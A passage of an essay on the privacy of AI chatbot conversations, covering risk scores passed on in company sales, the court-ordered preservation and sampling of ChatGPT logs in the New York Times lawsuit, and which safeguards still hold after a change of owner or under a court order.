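If a buyer also gets the chats, handing over the scores adds less exposure than it seems, because the buyer could easily compute new ones. Analyzing one conversation from each of 21 million accounts would cost about $10,000 at the 2024 price of Anthropic's Clio. The scores do the most additional damage when someone gets them without the chats. This could happen if a thief copied only the table of scores, or if a user deleted a conversation but the score based on it remained.

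Scores can also be wrong, and a new owner may not know how wrong. The moderation filter in Deng's study mostly flagged healthy people acting out fights. An insurer or advertiser who sees only "high risk" can't allow for this the way a safety team that knows its own filter can.

Deleting every score before a sale would protect users' privacy, but the new operator would not know which users may be in danger. It could compute new scores from new conversations, though it might take weeks to see a pattern. A reasonable compromise would be to store only a current flag with a short expiry date, not a history of scores, and to transfer it only to a buyer who is required to keep the same safety system running.

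### A court order for ChatGPT's logs

A company can lose control of its users' conversations without being sold. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles and wanted to examine ChatGPT's logs for evidence that the chatbot reproduced those articles. On May 13, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

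OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. Under the order, it had to keep deleted conversations from free accounts and most paid consumer accounts. The order didn't affect business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to retain nothing. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, after about four and a half months, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

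The Times asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million, chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, which it estimated made up less than 0.01 percent of the sample, or fewer than 2,000. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details and hand over all 20 million. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, finding that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the logs protected users well enough.

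These protections are substantial. The Times's lawyers were looking for copied articles and couldn't publish what they read. But the people who wrote the conversations weren't parties to the case, and most had no way of knowing whether the sample included theirs. Removing identifying details also works better for one random conversation than for a linked record of one person's conversations, where small clues can together reveal who the person is.

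In other lawsuits, one side may want the conversations themselves. If the woman who asked about leaving her partner later divorces him, his lawyer might request her chats as evidence. US federal courts protect confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists, but that protection may not cover her chats because an AI model isn't licensed.

### Safeguards that outlast the company

The two disputes suggest a simple test for any safeguard, which is whether it still works when the company no longer makes the decisions.

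| Safeguard | After a change of owner | Under a court order |
|---|---|---|
| Never collecting the data | Nothing to transfer | Nothing to hand over |
| Having deleted the data and all backups | Nothing to transfer | Nothing to hand over |
| Planning to delete the data later | New owner may change the plan | Court can suspend it |
| Adding noise to answers on the phone | Buyer gets only noisy answers | Court gets only noisy answers |
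| Leaving the only key with the user | Buyer can't read old records | Company can't decrypt them, but the user may have to |
| Replacing names with codes | Buyer may also get the key | Court can order the company to hand over the key |
| Terms in a judge's sale order | Bind the buyer if somebody enforces them | Don't prevent a later order |
| Privacy policy or public statement | New owner may be able to change it | Doesn't override the order |

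A two-group trial can use the strongest safeguards, but training a reward model on single replies requires keeping each linked record until the outcome is known. Regular deletion still limits how many people a sale would expose. If 10,000 volunteers join each month and the developer destroys each record after six months, a sale after three years would expose about 60,000 people instead of 360,000. A court preservation order as long as OpenAI's would undo part of that benefit by leaving the developer with up to ten and a half months of conversations.

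The developer has to delete linked records on schedule while it is still solvent. It could ask a university to hold the encryption key and destroy it if the company goes bankrupt, but US bankruptcy law invalidates many contract terms triggered by bankruptcy. Creditors could also object that the company was destroying something valuable. Linked records would probably be worth more to a buyer than ordinary chats, so the company would be under the most pressure to keep them when it was short of money.

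Leaving deletion to users protects far fewer people. Character.AI's users could still delete their accounts in early December. But after the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, only about 15 percent of its customers had asked it to delete their data by June. The case had been in the news for months, and several attorneys general had urged customers to request deletion.

User-held keys protect past conversations better than future ones. A new owner controls the app and could release an update that sends the key or the unencrypted text to its servers. Google's approach of listing approved programs in a public log would let outsiders notice some such changes, but only if someone checked the log. User-held keys also give no protection if the company keeps a readable copy of the conversations on its servers.

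Even if the developer deleted every record in time, the buyer could still acquire the reward model, which predicts from a conversation how someone will be doing in six months. The buyer could use it to score how likely anyone who types into the app is to be unhappy by then, and sell advertisers a list of the users at risk.
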